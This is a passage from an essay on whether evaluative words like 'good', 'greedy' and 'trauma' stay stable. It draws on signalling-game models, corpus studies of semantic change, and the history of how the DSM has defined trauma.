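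Now suppose the fishers have to guess the level, and the penalty is the square of their error. The best guess is the average of the levels that a signal covers. If one signal covers levels 1 to 4, the guess is 2.5 and the errors are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a mean squared error of 1.25. The errors for 5 to 8 are the same. But if the fishers use the signals that worked well for boating, both groups have an average of 4.5, and the mean squared error is 9.25 in one group and 1.25 in the other. The overall error is 5.25, the same as if they ignored the lookout and guessed 4.5 every day.

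A second population, made up of cattle drovers, uses the same river. They can wade across at levels 1 and 2, but at any other level they must take the long road to the bridge. Their best pair of signals for action therefore separates levels 1 and 2 from levels 3 to 8. Their best pair for guessing the level is the same as the fishers', because the frequency of the levels and the penalty for a bad guess are the same for both populations.

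| Grouping of the levels | Fishers succeed | Drovers succeed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50% | 75% | 5.25 |
| 3–6 / 1, 2, 7, 8 | 100% | 75% | 5.25 |
| 1–2 / 3–8 | 75% | 100% | 2.25 |
| 1–4 / 5–8 | 50% | 75% | 1.25 |
| 1–2 / 3–4 / 5–6 / 7–8 | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |

Each population would naturally call the levels at which it can go out "good" and the others "bad". The fishers would call level 4 good and level 2 bad, and the drovers would do the opposite, even if they agreed completely about the river.

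The example depends on what the players have to predict. If the fishers had to forecast whether a launched boat would come home, "good" would be the ideal word. So "good" can also help people predict the world, but mainly when they want to know about boats. The water level matters to fishers, drovers, millers and anyone downstream, so a mind that doesn't know what it will have to predict next would do better to track the level.

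The last row of the table suggests another objection, that the conflict arises only because the lookout has so few words. With four signals, the lookout can serve both populations perfectly and also allow a very good guess at the level. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) proposes that natural kinds are roughly categories of this sort, which best serve both us and a wide range of agents with other aims. By that standard, the four-way grouping is closer to a natural kind than the fishers' "good" is. But a speaker can't always add more words, because dividing past cases into more categories leaves fewer in each to learn from. *Categorization in Games* (Jehiel and Mohlin, 2025) models players who face this trade-off when they group situations to predict what their opponents will do. Each category needs enough observations, and its members must be similar enough for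 those observations to be informative.

Even with four signals, the fishers might keep "good" as shorthand for the two they respond to by launching. The word would add nothing to what they know about the river.

### Signals that report and signals that direct

A signal in the basic Lewis game can be read as either a description or a command. Signal 0, for example, could mean "the world is in state A" or "do the act that suits A". Lewis suggested that a signal is a report if the receiver has to work out what to do, and a directive if the sender has already worked it out. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, builds this into a game in which both players also choose whether to deliberate. In one state, the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act at once, and in the other state it is the reverse. Evolution almost always leads to an arrangement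 with one report and one directive.

Vervet monkeys may use some alarm calls as directives and others as reports. They usually run straight up a tree when they hear the leopard alarm, which suggests that it is a directive. They stand up and look around when they hear the snake alarm, which suggests that it is a report. A doctor who tells a patient what to take without explaining what is wrong is also giving a directive.

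Kevin Zollman objected that, in Huttegger's game, anyone who hears a signal can infer both the state and the act, so the signals don't differ in what they convey. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes Zollman's own game, in which two receivers must always do different things. In one state, Ann should do X and Ben should do Y, and in the other state they should swap. The sender can report the state by sending both the same signal and leaving each to work out what to do, so a signal always goes with the same state but prompts different acts. Or the sender can direct the receivers by sending each the signal for the act they should do. Each signal then prompts the same act from whoever receives it, but goes with different states.

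By this test, "good" resembles a directive. When the lookout calls "level 2" to everyone, the drovers cross and the fishers stay home. To get the same result with evaluative words, the lookout must tell the drovers that the river is good and the fishers that it is bad. Both groups respond to "good" by going out, so the word has the same evaluative role for both, but it applies to different river levels for each.

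The resemblance has limits, since people also use "good" where there is nothing to do, as when a historian writes that the river was good for boats in 1750. Huttegger discusses a further difficulty, which is that moral sentences such as "stealing is wrong" have the grammar of reports. Following the philosopher William Harms, Huttegger suggests that such signals develop where a community already has a convention about how to behave. The relevant state is that somebody has broken the convention, and the relevant act is to return to it. On this account, a speaker who calls something wrong can be mistaken, but the standard for judging this is the community's own convention.

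Thick terms look more like the signals in Lewis's original game, which tie a state to a response. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, calls such meanings hybrids of assertion and directive, and "cruel" plausibly has a meaning of this kind.

Signaling can succeed without ever separating describing from directing. In Chen's own game, each message has two parts, and the receiver sometimes needs a further fact that the sender can't see. In the best arrangements, neither the sender nor the receiver ever makes an avoidable mistake. In some of these, one part of the message describes the situation and the other marks whether the receiver can act on that description alone. In the rest, at least one part has no separate meaning. When simulated learners reached one of the best arrangements, the two parts had separate meanings only about a third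 of the time.

### How coordination can keep a word steady

The fishers' use of "good" stays stable because they lose boats when they misuse it. For some evaluative words, the penalty for misuse may come entirely from other speakers. Suppose a boat's owner takes from one tenth to eight tenths of the catch, with each share equally common, and every boat needs two crew members. Each crew member calls the owner "greedy" and refuses to sail if the share exceeds some limit. If both sail or both refuse, both do well. If they disagree, they quarrel and lose the day.

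If everyone's limit is four tenths except for one hand who allows six, that hand will quarrel with every partner when the owner takes five or six tenths, which happens a quarter of the time. The hand would do better to adopt the usual limit. The same would be true if everyone else's limit were two tenths or seven, so every possible limit is stable once the whole village uses it.

No one makes a world prediction, because everyone can see how much the owner takes. The hands don't need to make usage predictions either, although these would help them. Like the players with the urns, they only have to repeat what has worked, which for them means what has avoided quarrels. Other people provide the error signal by quarrelling.

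This error signal keeps the villagers' limits close to one another, but it doesn't hold them at any particular value. Two hands whose limits are *s* and *t* tenths disagree about |*s* − *t*| of the eight possible shares, so a hand who wants to quarrel as little as possible should adopt the median limit of the others. If careless learners happen to move the median from four tenths to five, the people who still use four will quarrel too often and will tend to switch to five. Nothing pushes the median back to four, so the word's meaning can drift.

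The example also assumes that the hands want only to agree. The signalling games above similarly assume complete common interest, which is doubtful for many evaluative words. An owner would like "greedy" to begin at nine tenths, while a hungry crew would prefer three tenths. Such conflicts could push the limit in one direction or make it less stable, so pure coordination games probably understate the conflict involved when a community settles on a use.

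### Payoffs also have causes

Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that, at least in this case, the world partly determines the payoffs and therefore which signals are selected. The fishers call levels 3 to 6 good because of the depth of their boats and the force of the current. A lookout who started to call level 8 good would soon find that this was a mistake.

O'Connor makes much the same reply to the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who argues that perception need not match reality because evolution rewards fitness rather than accuracy. O'Connor accepts that payoffs shape categories, but points out that Hoffman's conclusion also requires payoffs to have little to do with how the world is. That is implausible, because similar acts usually succeed in similar situations. A vervet should do the same thing whether a leopard is 20 feet away or 21. But the same act often succeeds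 in different situations too. If one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, a single category can cover both. Categories shaped by payoff therefore tend to group similar things, but they may also include very different things, as the fishers' "bad" does.

The reply also helps to explain some changes in meaning. If the fishers bought shallower boats, they could launch at level 2 and would soon call that level good. Those who kept to the old use would miss a day's catch whenever the river stood at level 2. Because this error signal would drive the change, it would not be drift in the sense used here. Barrett suggests that changing payoffs provide a simple model of how descriptive language changes during scientific inquiry.

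Even some of the standard examples of convergence involve payoffs. In the example of the forager and the death caps, "edible" groups mushrooms by what they do to the person who eats them. An animal that could safely digest death caps would have no reason to group mushrooms the same way.

The convergence argument therefore applies to words like "good" only if the speakers have the same needs. Fishers and drovers who need different water levels can study the same river for centuries, correct every mistake, and still disagree about which levels are good. Humans share many needs, including food, sleep and freedom from severe pain, so this condition may often hold for them. That gives some reason to expect separate communities to agree on central cases of "harm".

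For "greedy", the payoffs depend partly on the rest of the village, so the reply is weaker. Events could still rule out some limits. If the village tolerated owners who took eight tenths, the crews might starve or move away. But the village could probably survive with a limit of three tenths or five tenths, and either way only the neighbours would correct someone who departed from the local limit.

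## How words such as "terrific" and "dirty" have changed

If nothing outside the village fixes the limit for "greedy", that limit should change over the generations, and so should the uses of similar words. Descriptive words should change less, because events can correct how people use them. Linguists have measured a good deal of change in both kinds, but some study how a word's meaning has changed, while others study which words have expressed a given meaning. These approaches can give very different accounts of the same history.

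As *The counting principle makes number words unique* points out, "nice" goes back to the Latin for "not knowing", and English needed "ignorant" to express that meaning once "nice" had acquired others. The word turned from an insult into a compliment, but the old meaning changed only in form, since people went on disapproving of ignorance under a new name.

### Words that changed polarity

In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) tracked whether words were positive, negative or neutral (their polarity) over 150 years of English. Nobody in 1850 had asked readers to rate words, so they inferred each word's polarity from the words used near it.

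For each decade, they counted which words occurred close together in a large collection of American texts and condensed the counts into a list of 300 numbers for each word, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then built a network by linking each word to the words with the most similar lists. As "seed" words, they chose ten positive ones, including "good", "lovely" and "happy", and ten negative ones, including "bad", "horrible" and "evil".

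Imagine a walker who sets out from the positive seeds, follows links at random, and keeps going back to the seeds to start again. Let *P* be the share of time this walker spends at a particular word, and *N* the share for a second walker who starts from the negative seeds. The word's score is

*P* / (*P* + *N*)

so a word that the first walker visits three times as often as the second scores 0.75. Hamilton and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and sorted the words into positive, neutral and negative.

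A comparison of average scores for 1850–1880 and 1970–2000 showed that more than 5% of the positive and negative words had switched sides. More than 25% of all words had changed label, counting moves into and out of the neutral group.

"Terrific" used to mean "causing terror" and now means something like "excellent". Both its extension and its evaluative role have changed, because people now apply it to good dinners and use it to praise them. "Pathetic" was once close to "passionate" and is now close to "weak". "Lean" seems to have changed mainly in its evaluative role. It still describes bodies with little fat, but its neighbours used to include words for weakness and now include words for muscularity. "Worldly" is similar, since familiarity with worldly things once counted as sinful and now often counts as sophisticated.

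Probably no event could have corrected the first person to call a dinner terrific. The dinner would have tasted the same whatever the speaker called it. A listener might have been puzzled, but could usually have worked out the meaning from the speaker's face.

The most recent study, *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2026), compared the 1910s with the 2000s by a different method. It used a language model to estimate how strongly each of 8,570 words evoked 65 features, such as vision, harm and happiness. "Terrific" ranked first among words that gained positive meaning. But the study found no sign of some changes that earlier researchers had reported, such as "hysteria" becoming more positive or "dynamic" becoming more negative.

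Oda and colleagues also report that about 75% of the words moved in a negative direction and only about half in a positive one, and infer that words tend to get worse. This doesn't follow, because they measured negative movement by the largest change in any of seven unpleasant features, but positive movement by the larger change in just two pleasant ones. With seven features instead of two, more words will show an increase in at least one by chance.

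### What the polarity scores leave out

In Hamilton and colleagues' study, "good" and "bad" can't change polarity, because they are among the seed words the method uses to define positive and negative. The researchers checked in the *Oxford English Dictionary* that the seeds had kept a strong and stable polarity. They also repeated the calculation with random sets of seven seeds from each list to measure how much the scores depended on particular seeds. This guards against one odd seed, but if all the words of praise had swapped places with all the words of blame, the network would have had the same shape and the scores would not have changed.

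The dictionary check is some evidence that a few thin terms kept their evaluative role for 150 years. It doesn't establish that such stability is typical, since Hamilton and colleagues chose the seed words for being stable. It also doesn't show whether people kept applying the terms to the same things, because the polarity scores measure which words people use for praise and contain very little information about what they praise. For example, a reader in 1850 and a reader in 1990 would both have taken "a good wife" as praise, though they might well have praised different women.

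The figure of 25% probably also includes many mistakes. When Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on texts from the 2000s against an existing list of positive, negative and neutral words, it scored 53 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1), where giving every word the commonest label scores 24. To see why this matters, suppose that a method finds the right label 60% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels. It gives an unchanged word the same label in two periods with probability

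0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

provided that its mistakes in the two periods are independent. So 56% of words would appear to change even if none did. The reported figure is lower, presumably because Hamilton and colleagues averaged over several decades, and because a word that misleads the method in one period often misleads it in the next. But some unknown part of the 25% must be error. The 5% is more trustworthy, since a word has to cross the whole neutral zone to count. Given one positive and one negative word, the method ranked them correctly about 84% of the time.

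Hamilton and colleagues applied the same method to 250 Reddit forums and found differences between communities of the same period. "Soft" was negative in a sports forum but positive in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum about women's perspectives, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative only in r/TwoXChromosomes. Some of this could be because the same thing has different consequences in different communities, as it does for the fishers and drovers, since a soft defender loses matches.

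Hostility between forums, however, did not seem to make them disagree more about which words are positive or negative. Hamilton and colleagues compared how pairs of forums ranked their most strongly positive and negative words. The rankings from r/TwoXChromosomes had a correlation of 0.58 with those from r/TheRedPill, a men's forum it often trades attacks with, but only 0.41 with those from the sports forum. Perhaps people who quarrel agree more than people who never meet because they have to understand each other's insults. Two pairs of forums are weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if other speakers correct how we use these words.

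### How fast languages replace their words

In *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution*, Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007) estimated how often Indo-European languages had replaced their words for 200 everyday meanings, such as "mother", "three" and "dirty", taken from a standard list by the linguist Morris Swadesh. They counted words as the same form if they were cognate, meaning they descended from a single ancestral word. English "hand" and German "Hand" are cognate, but Spanish "mano" has a different origin, so one form must have replaced another somewhere in the family tree.

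"Dirty" was the fastest of the 200, with about 0.0009 replacements a year. If the chance of replacement is a constant *r* per year, a word survives for *t* years with probability e^(−*rt*). Setting this equal to one half gives the half-life:

*t* = ln 2 / *r* = 0.693 / 0.0009 ≈ 770 years

*Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words* (Vejdemo and Hörberg, 2016) uses 15 Slavic and Germanic languages to illustrate that the words for some meanings are replaced faster than the words for others. The words for "tongue" in these languages all descend from one ancestor, while the words for "dirty", including German "schmutzig" and Polish "brudny", descend from eight.

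Pagel and Meade (2018) repeated the analysis in *The deep history of the number words* with new data on 103 languages, and "dirty" again had the fastest replacement rate. The rate was lower this time, at 0.00061 a year according to Pagel's 2025 *Correction* to the paper, which implies a half-life of about 1,140 years. (The correction gives 1,066 years, but that figure fits the fastest rate in the Austronesian family.) The average half-life was 3,465 years. The slowest word, "two", had a half-life of about 147,000 years, some twenty times the age of the Indo-European family. A figure that large means there were hardly any replacements to measure.

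These half-lives are best read as summaries of the past rather than forecasts. In *Investigations in item stability*, Arnold (2012) tested the old idea that languages replace basic vocabulary at a constant rate and found no support for it.

"Dirty" is a thick term, since people usually use it both to describe something as soiled and to express disapproval. The rate of change measures how often languages replace the word's form, so a high rate doesn't show that the meanings of evaluative words are especially unstable. Languages could replace the word every century while their speakers kept the same views about what is dirty. A German who calls a boot "schmutzig" and a Pole who calls it "brudny" will mostly agree about which boots are dirty, and both will expect trouble if the boots go on the carpet.

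Some plainly descriptive meanings have also had many different words. Pagel and Meade count 43 unrelated words for "husband" in the Indo-European languages and 37 for "wife". Swedish words for "boy" can be popular for a few decades and then disappear, according to *The Effect of Semantic Properties on Rates of Cross-linguistic Lexical Change* (2019).

"Good" and "bad" are also on Swadesh's list, but their replacement rates have the same limitation. English "good" and Spanish "bueno" are unrelated forms, yet they have much the same evaluative role. A shared form can be just as uninformative. Arnold mentions that the Persian word for "bad" is also "bad", which is a coincidence.

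### Synonyms, pictures and euphemisms

Vejdemo and Hörberg looked for features that make languages replace some words sooner than others. They began with 167 meanings expressed by nouns, verbs and adjectives, leaving out grammatical words such as "and" and "who" because these behave differently. Frequency had the largest effect, accounting for about 16% of the variation in replacement rates beyond what the other features explained. Common words lasted longer. The number of synonyms accounted for 12.5%, and words with many synonyms were replaced sooner. Words that are easy to picture lasted longer (6%), as did words with many senses (3%).

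Once they allowed for these features, they found no significant difference between nouns, verbs and adjectives. This matters because many evaluative words are adjectives, which Pagel and colleagues had found were replaced faster than nouns and verbs.

Given these findings, we would expect languages to replace many evaluative words fairly quickly, whether or not people use them to make predictions. For example, "wicked" is harder to picture than "stone" and has many more near-synonyms. "Good" also has many synonyms, but it is so common that the two effects might cancel out.

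A defender of the convergence argument could reply that how easily we can picture something roughly indicates how easily we can discover our mistakes about it. Stones are easy to picture, but they are also easy to point at, and a mistake about a stone soon becomes obvious. That may be right, but we would see the same correlation if words for things we can picture were simply easier to remember.

A lasting attitude toward something may sometimes cause the words for it to change. People replace a word for something unpleasant or embarrassing with a politer one, the new word picks up the old associations, and they replace it in turn. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the euphemism treadmill. In several Romance languages, words for "girl" have also changed much more often than words for "tree", and one explanation is that the words for "girl" keep attracting unwanted associations.

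Vejdemo and Hörberg tried to test this more generally with ratings of arousal, or how strongly a word stirs people's emotions. Arousal had no significant effect. But they did not include ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the words were, so we can't tell from their study whether evaluative words as such are less stable.

The number words show how hard it is to separate the possible causes. Pagel and Meade suggest that they last so long partly because there are few alternatives that could replace them. Almost everyone who counts three objects will say "three", whereas some people say "thunderstorm" where others say "lightning storm". But mistakes with number words are also unusually easy to notice. A customer who asks for three loaves and gets four knows at once that something has gone wrong.

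### Emotion and colour words across languages

Comparing languages gives more direct evidence of extension, because it can show which things speakers group together. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared words for 24 emotions in 2,474 languages using colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. The Persian word "ænduh", for example, covers both grief and regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. This suggests that the two groups of speakers think of grief somewhat differently.

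For each of 20 language families, Jackson and colleagues drew a network in which two emotions are linked if languages express them with the same word. They then divided each network into clusters and measured how well the clusters of different families matched, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Emotion words averaged 0.09, while colour words, which they analysed in the same way, averaged 0.35. When they kept only pairs of clusters that matched better than chance, the averages rose to 0.22 for emotion words and 0.41 for colour words.

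Language families spoken closer together grouped emotions more similarly (the correlation between distance and agreement was about −0.26). We would expect this if people inherit such groupings from their ancestors or pick them up from neighbours.

Still, the variation had limits. Jackson and colleagues asked 200 people online to rate the emotions on six dimensions, and tested which ratings best predicted the clusters. Valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyse. Activation (how much it stirs up the body) was best in the other six. Languages seldom put pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the same cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

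"Grief" and "anxiety" mainly describe how someone feels, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.35 doesn't measure the difference between evaluative and descriptive words. They also differ from "red" in a way that could matter more, because nobody can point to grief as they can to a red berry. And people everywhere have much the same eyes, so agreement about colour may not come from the need to predict.

The pleasantness result is more relevant to "good". It fits earlier work by the psychologist Charles Osgood, who asked people to rate words on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow, and looked for patterns in the answers. Much of the variation fell along three dimensions, which were evaluation, potency and activity, and evaluation was usually the most important. Osgood and colleagues later found the same three dimensions in more than twenty language communities, using adjectives supplied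 by speakers in each one.

Humans therefore seem to share a dimension that runs from good to bad, and their bodies may well explain why. Jackson and colleagues connect valence with the processes that keep the body's internal state in balance, and all speakers have these processes. But two communities can share the dimension and disagree about where something belongs on it, such as whether pork is good or bad. The studies support a common evaluative role and some agreement about which feelings are pleasant, but communities can still differ greatly in which things they call good or bad.

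### Emotion words and bird names

Xu, Stellar and Xu (2021), in *Evolution of emotion semantics*, compared an emotional and an unemotional vocabulary directly. For each word, they found the 100 nouns closest to it in meaning in an earlier and a later decade of printed books. Their measure of change is

1 − (number of neighbours in both lists) / (number in either list)

If 50 neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain 150 different words, and the change is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67.

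Between the 1970s and the 1990s, bird names changed more overall than words for emotions. This is the opposite of what one would expect if contact with the world keeps words steady. But there were only 41 bird names, and few people are likely to have started calling different birds "robins" in those twenty years. Authors presumably started writing different things about birds.

The lists of neighbours also contain a lot of noise. In the 1990s the nearest neighbours of "infatuation" were "inhomogeneity", "palates" and "pleurisy", which are unrelated to it in meaning. Other lists show a real change, such as those for "zest", which was close to "relish" and "enjoyment" in the 1890s and to "juice" and "teaspoons" by the 1990s.

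Xu and colleagues studied a longer period, from the 1890s to the 1990s, and found that common emotion words changed less than rare ones in both English and French. The most typical emotion words, such as "anger" and "joy", also changed less. "Disgust" stayed close in meaning to words for other unpleasant emotions, while "awe" moved away from fear and sadness towards love and happiness. Whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant made no significant difference to how much its word changed. This does not settle whether evaluative words are less stable, because the test compared positive words with negative ones rather than strongly evaluative words with neutral ones.

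Xu and colleagues suggest that common words change more slowly because someone who uses a common word in a new way will be misunderstood more often than someone who does the same with a rare word. If this is right, the error signal comes from other speakers, and it would help keep both "water" and "good" stable because people say them so often. A study that found "water" more stable than "depraved" would need to rule out this effect of frequency before attributing the difference to prediction.

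The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) applied two measures of change in word meaning to English, French and German texts. The standard one measures how far a word has moved relative to the whole vocabulary, and their new one measures how much its similarity to its nearest neighbours has changed. Verbs changed relatively more by the standard measure, and nouns by the new one. Adjectives and adverbs behaved like verbs. Since "cruel" and "fair" are adjectives and "water" and "tree" are nouns, a researcher could make either group look less stable by choosing the measure.

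### When change is a response to the world

Many descriptive words have changed too. "Virus" can now mean a computer program, "cell" can mean a telephone, and "plane", which once meant only a flat surface, now more often means an aircraft. Oda and colleagues sorted the 500 words that had changed most into ten types of change. Only two types concerned positive or negative meaning, and the rest concerned matters such as sound, transport and food.

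Such changes are not failures of predictive pressure, since people had built aircraft and needed to talk about them, much as fishers who buy shallower boats need to call different river levels good. A word may change because its users are keeping up with the world, or stay the same for centuries because nothing tests it. So even a perfect measurement showing that evaluative words change faster would not establish that they drift. That would also require knowing what caused each change and whether anything could have corrected it.

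None of these studies measured how readily events expose the misuse of a word. A more direct test could compare words that are alike in other respects. "Poisonous" and "disgusting" both warn people off food, but someone who wrongly calls a mushroom harmless may end up in hospital, while someone who wrongly calls it delicious risks only an unpleasant meal. Old cookery books and herbals record which plants and animals their authors considered poisonous or disgusting. If the need to predict limits changes in what a word applies to, the list of poisonous things should have changed mainly where people discovered mistakes, while the list of disgusting things should have changed with fashion and neighbours' opinions.

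## "Trauma" and "mental disorder" in clinics and in ordinary speech

Psychiatry offers a similar comparison between two uses of one word. A psychiatrist who diagnoses post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after a car crash expects, for example, nightmares, avoidance of roads and some improvement with therapy. If patients with this diagnosis keep differing from these expectations, psychiatrists have a reason to change its definition. Someone who calls an exam "traumatic" over dinner expects nothing in particular to follow, and nobody checks later. Both speakers also make an evaluation, because calling an event a trauma treats it as a serious harm and suggests that the person deserves help.

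"Mental disorder" likewise groups people by how they think, feel and behave, which allows predictions, and implies that something is wrong with them. If the need to predict keeps the meanings of such words stable, those meanings should change less among specialists than in ordinary speech, and specialists should change them mainly when predictions fail.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed that words for harm had been widening for decades, and called this concept creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) distinguishes horizontal creep, in which people extend a concept to new kinds of cases, from vertical creep, in which they extend it to milder ones. Psychologists have extended "bullying" in both ways. In the 1970s they used it for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power.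 They later applied it to behavior in offices and on the internet, which is horizontal creep, and to single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep.

"Trauma" once meant only a physical wound. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, trace four extensions over the past century: from body to mind, from extraordinary events to ordinary ones, from direct experience to indirect, and from individuals to groups.

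In these cases the word came to cover more things, while its evaluative role stayed roughly the same. People who began to call exclusion at work "bullying" presumably wanted others to condemn it as they condemned cruelty in the playground. Haslam attributes the widening mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm in Western societies. Another possible cause is that serious harms have become rarer, so people apply the old words to milder ones, as students did with "blue" in the laboratory.

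### Measuring breadth

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, looked for creep in "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". They compared 825,628 abstracts from psychology journals, published between 1970 and 2017, with 253,597 general American texts from the same years, including novels, newspapers and television scripts.

They counted a word as broad if it occurred in very different contexts. For each decade, they drew 50 sentences containing the word and gave each sentence a vector, or list of numbers, by averaging the vectors of the words near the target. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

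cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty sentences make 1,225 pairs, and a lower average similarity means the word has a broader meaning. Vylomova and Haslam repeated the draw ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

They found that "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, while "trauma" and "prejudice" had stayed about the same. The broadening was clearest for "addiction", whose nearest neighbours in the abstracts of the 1980s included "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone", and by the 2010s also included "internet", "cybersex" and "gaming". In the general texts, "addiction" stayed close to words for drugs and alcohol.

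The result for "trauma" is surprising because the word is a standard example of concept creep. Psychology articles also mention it 25 times as often as they did half a century ago, according to the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*. The words used near it did shift from physical injury towards psychological distress, but a word can move to new contexts that are no more varied than the old ones.

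The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because authors may start to write new things about the same objects, as they apparently did with birds. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) tracked "mental health", "mental illness" and, for comparison, the neutral word "perception" in 793,942 psychology abstracts and 244,552 general texts from 1970 to 2016. All three broadened in the abstracts. In the general texts, "perception" broadened and "mental health" narrowed. The trends were stronger for the two mental health terms, but some of the broadening in the abstracts probably has nothing to do with harm. Psychologists may write about more subjects than they used to.

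### Measuring severity

Breadth mostly reflects horizontal creep. To detect the vertical kind, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023), in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, used existing ratings of how pleasant and how emotionally arousing people find thousands of English words, each on a scale from 1 to 9. They scored a word's severity as

(10 − pleasantness) + arousal

"Murder" scores about ten points higher than "calm". For each year from 1974 to 2017, the researchers then averaged the scores of the words that appeared within five words of "trauma" in the same psychology abstracts.

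Average severity fell, as Haslam's account predicts, but only slightly. The year accounted for 7% of the variation in severity (*p* = 0.048), or 12% counting only nouns (*p* = 0.013). Severity also tended to fall after years in which "trauma" was more frequent, so Baes and colleagues suggest that frequent use helps to make the word's meaning milder. That is possible, but they had only 35 yearly values for this test and chose the time lags by searching for the combination that fitted best.

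The prediction failed for other words, and for "trauma" in other texts. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the words near "anxiety" and "depression" to become less severe, but found that they became more severe in both psychology abstracts and general texts. One reason was that psychologists were writing "disorder" and "symptom" near "anxiety" more often. These words score 10.1 and 9.8, well above the average of 7.9 for words near "anxiety". The measure therefore partly reflects how clinical a text is, regardless of how bad the anxiety it describes is.

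Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, examined the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023 and found no significant change in the severity of the contexts in which "trauma" appeared. The names of specific disorders, such as "schizophrenia", appeared in milder contexts over time when analysed together. But of the 19 names common enough to analyse separately, 18 were stable and one rose in severity. The most likely explanation is that journalists began to write more about disorders that had always appeared in milder contexts, rather than that the names changed in meaning.

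### Psychologists and Reddit users

*A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media* (Iacob and Uban, 2026) is the corpus study that comes closest to comparing clinical and ordinary speech. Iacob and Uban followed 13 words, including "trauma", "bipolar" and "gaslighting", in psychology abstracts from 2010 onwards and in Reddit comments. Nine of the 13 broadened in the abstracts, all except "harassment", "prejudice", "toxic" and "OCD" (obsessive-compulsive disorder). Only three broadened in general Reddit forums: "trauma", "gaslighting" and "psychopath". The study classed every word as either broadening or narrowing, so some of these trends may be tiny.

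If testing predictions kept words from widening, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is rough, since abstracts and Reddit comments differ in many other ways. But research might not prevent widening, because a wider category can also support correct predictions. Suppose a psychologist extends "addiction" to video games, writes a questionnaire, and correctly predicts that people with high scores will sleep badly and fail their courses. This result doesn't count against the extension. Failed predictions would eventually discredit a category whose members had nothing useful in common, but many categories are useful, and researchers could call several of them "addiction".

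A narrower use of a word is not necessarily more accurate. The use of "narcissistic" has narrowed on Reddit, where people associate it with "abuse" and "mother", while psychologists associate it with "disorder" and "trait".

### "Trauma" in three manuals

Clinicians need definitions they can apply to patients. In the United States these usually come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). PTSD first appeared in the third edition, in 1980. *The Epidemiology of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that an early study called its inclusion a compromise. Veterans' groups wanted psychiatrists to recognise a "post-Vietnam syndrome", while some sceptics doubted that such a disorder existed. The psychiatrists settled on a diagnosis open to anyone who had been through a trauma, so they had to define "trauma".

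| Edition | Events that counted as traumatic | Reaction required at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 (DSM-III) | Events that would distress almost anyone and are outside usual human experience | None |
| 1994 (DSM-IV) | Actual or threatened death or serious injury, or a threat to physical integrity | Intense fear, helplessness or horror |
| 2013 (DSM-5) | Actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence | None |

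Psychiatrists soon found that many events they wanted the first definition to include, such as assaults and serious accidents, were fairly common. They therefore dropped the words about usual human experience, as *Treating PTSD* explains. This evidence did correct the definition, but it showed only how often the events happen, not which ones make people ill.

The 1994 definition was wider in some respects, and Baes and colleagues cite an estimate that it raised the number of people who counted as exposed to trauma by 22%. But it also required that a person had felt intense fear, helplessness or horror at the time. This requirement failed as a prediction, because some people, especially soldiers, developed the symptoms without that reaction. Verlinden, Schippers and colleagues (2013), in *What makes a life event traumatic for a child?*, note that several studies of adults and adolescents supported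 dropping the requirement. Its removal is a clear case of predictive pressure. According to *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD*, the 2013 edition dropped it because it had little clinical use and limited predictive value.

The list of qualifying events changed for a different reason. Critics had complained that the 1994 definition was too inclusive, and *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* describes how the next edition narrowed it, partly by removing the vague phrase "threat to physical integrity". Waking up during surgery still counts as a trauma, but learning that one has terminal cancer does not, however distressing it is, and neither does divorce or losing a job. So in 2013 psychiatrists widened "trauma" by dropping the required reaction and narrowed it by restricting the events, which is hard to describe as creep in one direction.

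### Who develops the symptoms

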